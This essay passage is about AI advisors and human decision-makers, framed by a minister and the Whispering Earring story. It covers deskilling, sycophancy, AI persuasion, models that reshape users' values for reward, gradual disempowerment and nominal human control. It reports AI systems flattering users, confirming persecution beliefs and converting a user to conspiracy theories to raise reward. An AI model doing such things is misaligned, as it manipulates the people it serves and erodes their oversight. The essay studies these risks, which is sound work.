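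*Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott Alexander, 2012) tells a short story about such an advisor, a magical object called the Whispering Earring. All its suggestions begin "Better for you if you...". It has no goal of its own and recommends whatever will make the wearer happiest, whether that is working hard or going home to bed. Its advice isn't always the best possible, but it is always better than what the wearer would have thought of alone.

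At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Later it suggests bedtimes and breakfasts, and eventually it directs individual muscles in a language of hisses and clicks that the wearer follows by reflex. Most wearers end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, has wasted away. A sage talks to the earring for two hours, then recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

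Because the earring is loyal and never wrong, the story tests the fourth premise separately from the others. It suggests this argument:

1. Each piece of advice is better, by the wearer's own standards, than what she would have chosen.
2. She therefore has a good reason to follow it each time.
3. People keep the ability to make decisions only by using it.
4. If she always follows the advice, she will eventually lose that ability.
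5. This is a serious loss, even if her life goes well by her own standards.

If the argument is right, a long series of sensible choices can take her somewhere she had good reason to avoid. The second step is open to doubt, because the choice that gives the best result today may not be best once she counts its effect on her. The earring's first advice seems to support this doubt. It tells every new wearer "Better for you if you take me off", and never repeats this. According to the story, everyone on record who disobeyed the earring regretted it. Everyone who kept it on disobeyed that first suggestion, so they presumably regretted doing so, however well their lives went.

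Real brains don't waste away like this, but a smaller loss would still matter for AI safety. Suppose the minister's advisor is right 90 per cent of the time. At first she notices four in ten of its mistakes, but after two years only one in ten. If she never overrules good advice, the pair's accuracy falls only from 94 to 91 per cent. An official reviewing the ministry's results might see nothing wrong, although the minister has lost most of her ability to stop a dangerous plan.

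### Whether the wearer survives

In a 2026 online exchange about the story, one writer described using an AI chatbot as a diary for a couple of months. The writer was getting tasks done that they had put off for years, but worried about giving up agency in return. They would ask the chatbot for feedback on job offers but wouldn't let it choose, and they thought using it to write an essay would be very wrong. They weren't sure whether the chatbot was like training wheels or whether their willpower would weaken from lack of use.

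A defender of the earring replied that the story doesn't show that the wearers are lost. They still live coherent lives with hardly any neocortex, so something must be storing their memories, plans and affections, and it is probably the earring. On this view, the wearer has gradually moved from the brain into the earring, which works better. The defender also argued that delegation is already normal. Nobody consciously works out which muscles to tighten to say a word, and people who take stimulants for attention deficit disorder don't usually feel that they have betrayed themselves. But the defender accepted that the warning might apply to current chatbots, which are much less reliable and loyal than the earring.

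Critics answered that the earring isn't a copy of the wearer, because it makes better decisions than she would. If the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a computer's moves, he would win more games but do less of the playing himself. The earring would also stop acting like the wearer as soon as acting differently would make her happier. When a reader in 2012 asked who cares *who* is living such a good life, Alexander asked in return whether the reader would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat the reader's brain, absorb its goals and live much the same life, only better.

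The advisor design fails whichever side is right. If the wearer is gone, no human is making the decisions. If she has moved into the earring, a machine is making them using a complete account of her goals, so the defender's reading amounts to an argument for a perfectly aligned agent.

Alexander later said he had meant something else. A reader on frontpage, a site for discussing technology news, quoted him as writing that the story "was about the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself". On this reading, someone who always knew the best choice without help would have a similar problem, because she would have nothing left to decide. Another reader objected that such a person's brain would be working hard instead of wasting away, and that the earring is plainly a separate character with its own mind. This seems right about the story as written, where brains waste away because people depend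 on someone else's thinking. But perfect foresight could still leave a person little freedom, even if she did her own thinking.

### Safer versions of the earring

One reader in 2012 proposed wearing the earring for only a day or two each week, and taking it off for a month if it ever suggested something without a plausible reason. This would give the wearer plenty of practice making her own decisions. But she would have to keep choosing to take it off, even in weeks when she most wanted its help.

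An earring that comes off by itself would solve that problem. In *The Diamond Earrings*, a variation on Alexander's story, each wearer gives the earring orders when putting it on. The earring forces the wearer to carry them out for a year, then returns to its pillar in the marketplace. Athletes come back extraordinarily fit and idlers well clothed, but they collapse and weep when it releases them. They can make decisions again afterwards, but they cannot change their minds during the year.

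An earring that explained its advice would let the wearer reject reasons she disagreed with. This would help only while she could follow the explanations. Even then, she could lose practice at reasoning for herself, because following a good explanation is easier than coming up with one. Explanations would no longer help at all by the time Alexander's earring was directing her muscles.

Another reader's main question was whether the earring helped people grow or held them at their current level. A third version would teach the wearer, so it would sometimes have to keep quiet and let her make a mistake. The minister's mistakes could kill people, so her advisor should probably do this only in exercises, such as replaying an old epidemic without telling her how it ended. This would protect her skill, but an advisor that chose all her exercises would also have a lot of influence over what she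 came to believe and care about.

### Lost skill

After two years of advice, the minister's skills, beliefs or values may have changed. Without the advisor, she may no longer be able to estimate how many beds her hospitals need. She may have come to believe that the virus spreads mainly in schools, or she may care less about lost schooling. Researchers can measure her skill by taking the advisor away, and can compare her beliefs with the facts. Values are much harder to test because there is no agreed standard to compare them with.

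The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

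The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so three months was probably too short for them to forget how to find adenomas. They may instead have got used to the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them. This would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but just as bad for a patient examined in the meantime.

The AI may also not have caused the drop. The clinics did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, at roughly 6 per 100 examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a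 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

A Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

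| Percentage of colonoscopies | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. They found growths more often in the last phase than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors who had found growths least often at the start did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. So the doctors showed no measurable loss of skill and no measurable learning from the AI, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a true fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, and the less experienced group's last figure comes mostly from four doctors.

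People who are still learning may be affected differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later work than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

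Studies of students suggest that the effect of AI help depends heavily on how it is given. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI help with mathematics on nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. An ordinary chatbot improved students' practice work by 48 per cent, but on a later exam without it they scored 17 per cent lower than students who never had it. Another version, which used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, improved practice work by 127 per cent and largely avoided the harm to exam scores. In a Harvard physics course, Greg Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class on the same material, and in less time.

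A minister wants the answer and has little time, so her AI advisor normally works like the ordinary chatbot. It could work more like the tutor in quiet weeks, but she would have to be willing to spend them practising a task that the advisor already does better.

### Altered beliefs

An advisor can also change what the minister believes, even if her skills stay intact. When training rewards approval, AI systems risk becoming sycophantic, meaning that they flatter people or agree with them too readily. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

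In two experiments with 1,604 people, some participants discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A minister who had quarrelled with a regional governor might therefore come away less willing to cooperate with him and more attached to the advisor that had encouraged her.

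These experiments measured people's views soon after the conversation, so they don't show what years of flattery would do. The effect could fade as people learn to discount praise, or build up because people choose to return to the flatterer.

Chatbots can also change political opinions when someone instructs them to. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring the messages to each person. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

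Persuasion can also correct mistakes. In an experiment published in 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI system that argued against it. The participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Whether such a lasting change is good depends largely on whether what the AI says is true.

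In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, led by Mrinank Sharma, published an analysis of 1.5 million real-world conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. An AI system rated how much each conversation risked distorting the user's beliefs, replacing the user's own value judgements, or leading the user to act against their own values. It rated the risk as severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

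In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that people were persecuting them. In others, it called a partner toxic or wrote complete messages about personal matters that users seemed to send unchanged. These risky patterns were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and became more common over time. Users rated the risky conversations more highly than the rest.

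Severe cases are rare, but at a rate of 1 in 1,300, 100 million conversations a day would still include about 77,000 of them. The study measured the potential for harm and usually couldn't establish whether anyone's life had gone worse. It also looked at separate conversations instead of following people over time, so it can't show whether someone who asks for a moral verdict every week gradually stops forming their own. Someone who consults an assistant about a relationship may already have been unsure what they valued.

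### Altered values and later approval

Suppose closing schools would prevent 1,000 hospital admissions, but a minister keeps them open because she thinks the lost schooling would be as bad as 1,400 admissions. Her AI advisor can forecast admissions precisely but can report much less about lost schooling, which is hard to measure. After two years of reading its briefings, she thinks the lost schooling would be only as bad as 600 admissions, so she closes the schools. By her old values, closing them is a net loss equivalent to 400 admissions, though it is a net gain of the same size by her new ones.

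If someone asks the person who takes the advice whether she is glad her views changed, she will probably say yes. But she is judging the change by the values it gave her, and she would approve for the same reason if the advisor had manipulated her. Her earlier disapproval doesn't settle whether the change was for the better either, since people often resist changes that they later have good reason to welcome. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that advice leaves her utility function unchanged.

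Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. In the usual model, a person has one reward function *R*, which scores whatever the AI does. In theirs, the score also depends on the person's state of mind *θ*, which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences, and which the AI's actions can change. If the score always comes from the person's current state of mind, the AI maximises

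$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the AI's action and *H* is the number of steps it plans for.

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob objects to the first one and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. After three steps the total is +100, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. If it counted only his final opinion, it would convert him even if it planned just one step ahead.

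Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a change most people would welcome. For example, Bob might dread going outdoors, and the AI might encourage him to take walks that he comes to love. An AI that sees only Bob's approval and disapproval can't tell the two cases apart.

They compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's views should count, and find a problem with each:

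| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI makes people easier to please |
| The person at the end | The AI may use any means that leave them satisfied |
| The person at the start | They can't outgrow views they later question |
| The person they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them do better than that |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of their views unchanged | The AI may have to do almost nothing |
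| The person at each moment, if the AI ignores the future | Some harmful influence works immediately |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version they could become, if all prefer the AI's help to none | The AI may have to do nothing |

Counting only the starting views can also backfire. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, which he then hates, and it keeps pushing him because his earlier self would have wanted it to. Wearers of the diamond earrings are in much the same position, but only for a year.

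Carroll and colleagues argue that training on people's ratings most resembles the second rule, because people judge an answer after it has had its effect on them. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose values are changing without a theory of whose judgement should count, and perhaps an AI could learn to do it acceptably too.

Friends probably manage this partly by looking at how someone changed. If the minister changed her mind after visiting schools and hearing from parents and doctors who disagreed, the change seems more likely to be her own than if she had read only her advisor's briefings. How she changed doesn't prove that her new values are better, but other people can check it without relying on her approval.

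In the schools example, the advisor changed the minister's values without trying to. It reported what it could measure, and she came to care more about what she read about every day. The same could happen with an advisor that doesn't care what she does and so would have no reason to change her values deliberately. Designs that remove an advisor's reasons to mislead don't prevent this.

### Human safety problems

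Wei Dai argues that people share some of the weaknesses of AI systems. A system that works well on data like its training data may behave badly on unfamiliar data. Someone can also search for an adversarial example, an input that makes the system fail. Dai suspects that people's values likewise make sense only in a fairly small range of situations and produce almost random answers outside it. He calls weaknesses like these human safety problems.

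If he is right, an AI that sincerely tries to help could still corrupt people's values. It might give them new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer them pleasures harder to resist than an addictive video game. It might also search for the argument a person finds most convincing and find one that is extremely persuasive but wrong. The minister could cause this herself by asking her advisor for the best possible case for a policy.

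One objection is that a person's values can't be wrong in this way, because they are the standard for judging everything else. Dai answers that an almost random reaction to a bizarre situation shouldn't count as what someone really values. In his example, a computer game turns out to have evolved creatures that seem conscious, and someone might have to decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, or to save it and never restart it. Most people have no settled view on this, so they might accept whatever answer an advisor argued for first.

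Another researcher doubted that people are as fragile as AI systems, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. Such reasoning has worked well in many settings that human ancestors never encountered. Dai agreed that reasoning and instinct can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and he thinks this protection is unlikely to hold against something much more persuasive than other humans.

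Dai also expects people to use AI to change each other's values deliberately, and thinks attackers will have an advantage. It is easy to measure whether manipulation has worked by checking whether people have accepted the new values or started behaving as intended. But a system that protects people has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to define the difference. The minister could refuse to listen to anyone, but then she would miss the arguments that ought to change her mind.

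As a remedy, he suggests an AI that ultimately answers to idealised humans, such as simulated people living together in a safe and familiar environment. It would learn from real people in the meantime, and could stop relying on them if their values became corrupted. A critic said he would often trust people in a difficult situation more than people reasoning about it from a distance. Others replied that the idealised humans could choose to go through the same experiences once they felt ready.

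Nobody can build this yet, but a minister could do something simpler. Before she starts using an advisor, she could write down how she would decide a few hard cases and why, and ask some colleagues who don't use it to do the same. A few years later they could all decide the cases again without looking at their old answers. If her answers had changed much more than theirs, she could ask what had changed her mind, though she wouldn't know which answers were right.

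## Pressure to remove the human from the decision

A minister who keeps her values and judgement through years of advice could still lose her part in the decision. The fifth premise is that she and her AI advisor perform well enough together that nobody removes her or reduces her role to a formality. Others could want to remove her because she takes time and may make the results worse, as people often do when their advisor is much better than they are.

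### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a decision takes ten minutes of the minister's thought and one minute of computing, or 11 minutes in total. Her officials then buy a machine that is 100 times faster, which cuts the computing to 0.6 seconds. She and the machine together still need 10.01 minutes, so they are only about 1.1 times faster than before. A rival who lets the same machine decide alone needs 0.6 seconds, about a thousandth of that time.

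If *h* is the human's time, *m* is the machine's original time and *k* is how many times faster the new machine is, the pair speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{h+m}{h+m/k}$$

However large *k* becomes, this can't exceed 1 + *m*/*h*, which is 1.1 here. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. With the old machine, removing the minister would have made decisions 11 times faster. With the new one, removing her would make them about 1,000 times faster, even though her own speed hasn't changed.

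How much harm the delay does depends on how fast the situation changes. A crew defending a ship against missiles doesn't have ten minutes to decide. But if infections double every three days, they grow by less than 0.2 per cent in ten minutes, so the minister loses almost nothing by thinking before she closes the schools. Even in a whole day, they would grow by only 26 per cent.

The number of decisions matters too. If the hospitals need 1,000 decisions a day about where to send ambulances, the minister can't make them all. She could instead spend ten minutes approving a rule and let the machine apply it 1,000 times. Her time averages 0.6 seconds per decision, and the pair takes only about twice as long as the rival. But she no longer sees the individual cases, so the rule has to contain everything she cares about, which is a smaller version of the problem of writing down a goal.

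### Why a tool might become an agent

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people will switch from AI systems that only advise to systems that act. His argument combines a claim about speed and cost with a claim about learning.

Branwen argues that AI agents outcompete AI advisors because they are faster and cheaper. If a person accounts for half the delay in a firm's automated trading, improving the software can at most double the trading speed. Customers also mostly want results, so an investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which share to buy for the next few microseconds. Branwen concedes that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the shift to agents, but he expects the pressure to remain.

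Removing people can also be expensive. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 400 million dollars in under an hour, yet its rivals went on trading at the same speed. Branwen is not surprised by the loss, because a firm that trades this fast can't have many people in a position to step in.

Branwen argues that acting makes a system more intelligent because it can choose what to learn from. For example, suppose a laboratory wants to find which of 1,000 temperatures is the lowest at which a vaccine spoils. An AI system that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests. With tests at random temperatures, it would need something like a thousand. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to only talk, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is a bad idea.

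This is a weaker argument against advisors. Many of Branwen's examples are choices a system makes inside its own computation, such as which part of a picture to examine or how long to think. AlphaGo, for instance, didn't need anyone's permission to play its practice games. An advisor could make all of these choices and still leave every decision about schools to the minister, though they make it harder to be sure that the advisor has no aims of its own.

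Learning about epidemics may require real experiments, such as closing schools in some districts and not in others. The minister could approve each experiment, but this would slow the learning, so the claim about learning is partly a claim about speed in this case. One critic of Branwen's position argues that large models get most of their intelligence from predicting a fixed body of data. If so, an advisor would lose little intelligence by not acting, and most of the pressure to remove the human would come from speed and cost.

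### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument about competition to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse to cooperate.

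If AI systems do the work that people do now, people achieve little by refusing to cooperate. They could lose their leverage without anyone planning it, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight falls behind one that doesn't, and firms that grow rich from AI can lobby against rules that would protect people's role. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would help people who lost their jobs, but would also make them depend on a government that no longer needed them.

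The researchers describe politicians who officially still make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. This looks just like the advisor design, so a country could keep the design on paper while its politicians lost the influence it was supposed to protect.

One critic, an economist, doubted that people were ever in control and thought AI systems were more likely to keep each other in check than to combine against people. A defender of the paper replied that AI systems wouldn't have to combine for the scenario to happen, because competition is enough to push people out.

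Other critics think advisors that faithfully served their users would solve the problem, since a minister's advisor would warn her that she was losing influence and help her keep it. One of the paper's researchers replied tentatively that loyal advisors might still be unable to get their users to cooperate with each other. Two countries in an arms race could each have an excellent AI diplomat and still not trust each other enough to stop. The disagreement is largely about whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at once, and there is little evidence either way.

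*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios, including this one, and points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A war or a frightened public could interrupt that progress. The argument for pressure to remove the human is more convincing about the direction of that pressure than about how strong it is.

### Real and nominal control

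The minister has real control if she would refuse a bad proposal and her refusal would stop it. If she would approve anything, or her refusal would change nothing, her control is nominal, even if she signs every order.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the speed of modern battle could reduce a human in the loop to clicking "accept, accept, accept". They think human approval of every small engagement may matter less than explicit approval of severe or escalatory attacks. Reserving approval for those attacks would give the person fewer decisions and more time for each.

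To make human control real, Hendrycks and colleagues would give AI systems fiduciary duties, including a duty to get informed consent for important decisions. People can give informed consent only if they know what they are agreeing to, so the proposal would also give them advanced forecasts of the long-term consequences.

The minister could compare old forecasts with what happened, as hurricane forecasters do, though she would have far fewer to compare. She could ask several companies' systems the same question, but they may agree because they learned from the same data. She would also have to know which consequences to ask about.

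The simplest test of whether control is real is to count refusals, but the count can mislead. Suppose three officials each review 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad:

| | Proposals refused | Bad proposals stopped | Good proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben refuses 20 at random | 20 | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average |
| Carla reads carefully | 25 | 15 | 10 |

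Ben refuses nearly as often as Carla but stops almost no bad proposals. A low refusal rate doesn't prove that the human's control is only nominal, either. If only one proposal in 10,000 were bad, even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything.

The ministry therefore has to find out whether the refusals are right. It could plant proposals with known flaws among the real ones. An official who misses one flaw in ten would catch 30 in a row only about 4 per cent of the time, so a perfect score on 30 is fairly good evidence that she misses fewer than one in ten. But it is weak evidence that she would catch flaws subtler than the ones the testers thought of, which a very capable advisor would be most likely to produce.

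*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing understanding directly. An independent auditor picks a piece of work at an AI company, and the people responsible explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the work's design, but they don't have to explain the AI model's behavior beyond what the industry knows. If they fail, they must pause the work and any release that depends on it until they can explain the work.

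A minister could be asked similar questions about a plan she had signed. If she couldn't answer them, her approval was probably nominal. Good answers would show that she knew enough to refuse for a good reason, although she might still have felt unable to while a neighbouring country moved faster.

### Evidence from software and AI research

Software companies are a good place to look for nominal control, because programmers usually review each other's changes and keep a record of the reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

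Review changed much more:

| Percentage of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 68 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 21 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 84 |

The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so their number grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. AI had sped up the writing but people remained the slow step, so the company bypassed them more often, as one would expect from the arithmetic of delay.

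The company may have been doing more human review than it needed, and a reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully. But developers reverse only the mistakes that somebody notices, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss other defects, incidents, and code that will be hard to maintain. Their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they provide much less evidence about rare, serious flaws.

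At the leading AI companies, people still take part in most of the work. Google DeepMind reported that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Anthropic, using a different measure, reported that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work as of August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved.

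Neither figure shows how much the people understood. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic's definition doesn't require any understanding, and they quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

An AI system has outperformed human experts at deciding what to try next in AI research, a job people might hope to keep. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had AI systems and human experts design experiments for AI research tasks. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. AI systems' efficiency on this measure had doubled every three months since December 2025.

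These tasks gave quick feedback, and their results were easy to check. An epidemic gives slower feedback and its results are harder to check, so the minister's judgement may stay useful for longer than a researcher's. On tasks like those in the experiment, a company that insists that humans make the choices now spends extra money and computing power, and needs a reason other than performance to continue.

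### Whether rules could keep a human in place

A rule that binds every competitor can take away the incentive to remove people. If the law requires every nuclear plant to have licensed operators, no plant can gain an advantage by doing without them. Bodkin and colleagues cite existing rules that certify people's knowledge in nuclear power, drug manufacturing and financial reporting, but note that those rules concern systems that people understand much better than they understand AI.

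Some laws already give a person a role in automated decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Article 14 doesn't clearly specify how much those people must understand.

The EU's 2016 data protection regulation gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But these rules protect people affected by a decision, such as someone refused a loan, and would not obviously stop a minister from signing whatever her AI advisor drafted.

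Rules are hardest to maintain between rivals who answer to no common authority. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", a narrower rule that perhaps covers only a few decisions.

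The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The quoted passage doesn't mention military decisions. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

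Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower but clearer understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put this in a written statement and that an official Chinese summary echoed it. This was probably easier to agree on because neither side gains much by making that decision a few minutes faster, whereas a drone that needs human permission to act may lose to one that doesn't.

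Domestic law could be more precise, but the United States is preparing to fight with more autonomous weapons. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability, judgement and skills as the US military adopts AI. Congress has not passed either. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

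A rival would also have trouble checking whether a person had really decided. If a country responds to an attack within half a second, nobody can have considered the response, but a ten-minute delay might only mean that an officer waited and then clicked "accept". Inspectors could learn more by asking the officer to explain the decision, as in a comprehension audit, but few armies would let a rival's inspectors do that.

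A ministry of health could accept such an audit more easily, because it has no enemy who would exploit the delay. This holds at least as long as someone on its staff can still explain the advisor's best plans.

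## Raising the decision-maker's own intelligence

If a ministry's staff can no longer explain their AI advisor's best plans, they could restrict it to simpler plans or try to become more capable themselves, as Engelbart and Vinge both hoped people would. A more intelligent minister could follow more of her advisor's reasoning and catch more of its bad advice, which would support the third premise. She would also contribute more to the result, giving others less reason to remove her, which would support the fifth premise.

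Greater intelligence would help less with delay. If a smarter minister takes five minutes to make a decision instead of ten, a rival whose machine decides alone in 0.6 seconds is still about 500 times faster.

### Becoming more capable and using something capable

Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, define enhancement as technology that improves someone's functioning beyond the normal range or gives them an ability that people normally lack. On the usual view, a calculator does neither, because it does the multiplication for its user. Erler and Müller use "intellectual augmentation" for a wider category that includes both enhancements and tools that merely lead to better decisions.

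Switching the machine off shows the difference between raising a decision-maker's own intelligence and giving her an AI advisor. A minister whose own memory has improved keeps that improvement, but one who relies on an AI advisor has only her original abilities, or somewhat less if she is out of practice.

Tools are more likely than enhancements that alter the brain to let a person's own abilities weaken from disuse. Such enhancements raise more questions about safety and about "cognitive liberty", the freedom from unwanted interference with one's neural processes.

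Erler and Müller think the loss of some skills doesn't matter. A man who lets a trusted advisor, human or artificial, manage his retirement savings may reasonably never learn to invest. But someone who always defers to a moral advisor, and can only repeat its reasons, has failed to develop an important part of himself.

One reply is that the advisor has become part of the decision-maker's mind. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that an outside resource can count as part of someone's mind if it is reliably available, easy to consult, and more or less automatically believed. This view is controversial, and it would do little to reassure the minister even if it were true. She is useful as a safeguard because she doesn't automatically believe her advisor, and the better the advisor met Clark's conditions, the less she would check it.

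Erler and Müller prefer the reply that an advisor can ask questions that make the user reason better, instead of supplying conclusions.

### Cyborgism

In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and a researcher known as janus proposed a more active way of using a language model. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction to the idea, describes it as using the models' intelligence while people keep control of the "dangerous bits", meaning agency. Kees and janus wanted to speed up alignment research before autonomous AI agents took control away from people, which they expected to happen by default.

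They start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has had no further training to make it helpful. It will continue any document, but has no preference about where the document goes. The user works through a program called Loom:

1. The user writes an opening, and the model produces several continuations.
2. The user picks a promising one, deletes the rest or keeps them for later, and asks for more from that point.
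3. The text grows into a tree, and the user can return to any branch.

A minister might write "By the third week of the closures, the main problem was" and read eight continuations from a language model. If she chose one of eight at each of 20 points, she would be choosing among about a billion billion possible texts without writing another word. Kees and janus call the combination of human and model a cyborg because only the human steers. However, she can choose only from the continuations the model generates, and plausible ones may be false.

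OpenAI was then planning to hand much of alignment research to automated assistants. Kees and janus objected that language models lacked what a good assistant needs, because they didn't pursue goals, lost the thread of long documents, didn't know basic facts about their situation such as the date, and behaved erratically. They argued that fixing these weaknesses would also bring a dangerous agent closer, since it would need the same abilities. By the time the assistants were good enough to make a large difference, there would be little time left to use them safely. Further training would also narrow what a model could produce and add preferences that its users couldn't see.

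The same objection applies to oracles. A good oracle has to try to answer the question, keep track of a long argument, know the current facts and be reliable. Kees and janus conclude that such an oracle would look much like an agent in a box.

They would rather treat the weaknesses as strengths. A model that produces one excellent idea and 49 useless ones is a bad assistant, but it may be very useful to a researcher who can recognise the good one.

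They list three ways the plan could fail:

- It may not help much. Most of the evidence for it was anecdotal.
- It may produce agents anyway, because making a system more useful often means letting it steer. A missile hits its target more often if it can correct its own course. Records of how people steer a model would also be good material for training a machine to replace them.
- Other researchers may use the tools to build more capable AI. This worried Kees and janus most. They suggested keeping the tools private if necessary, but recognised that this would be harder if the tools worked well.

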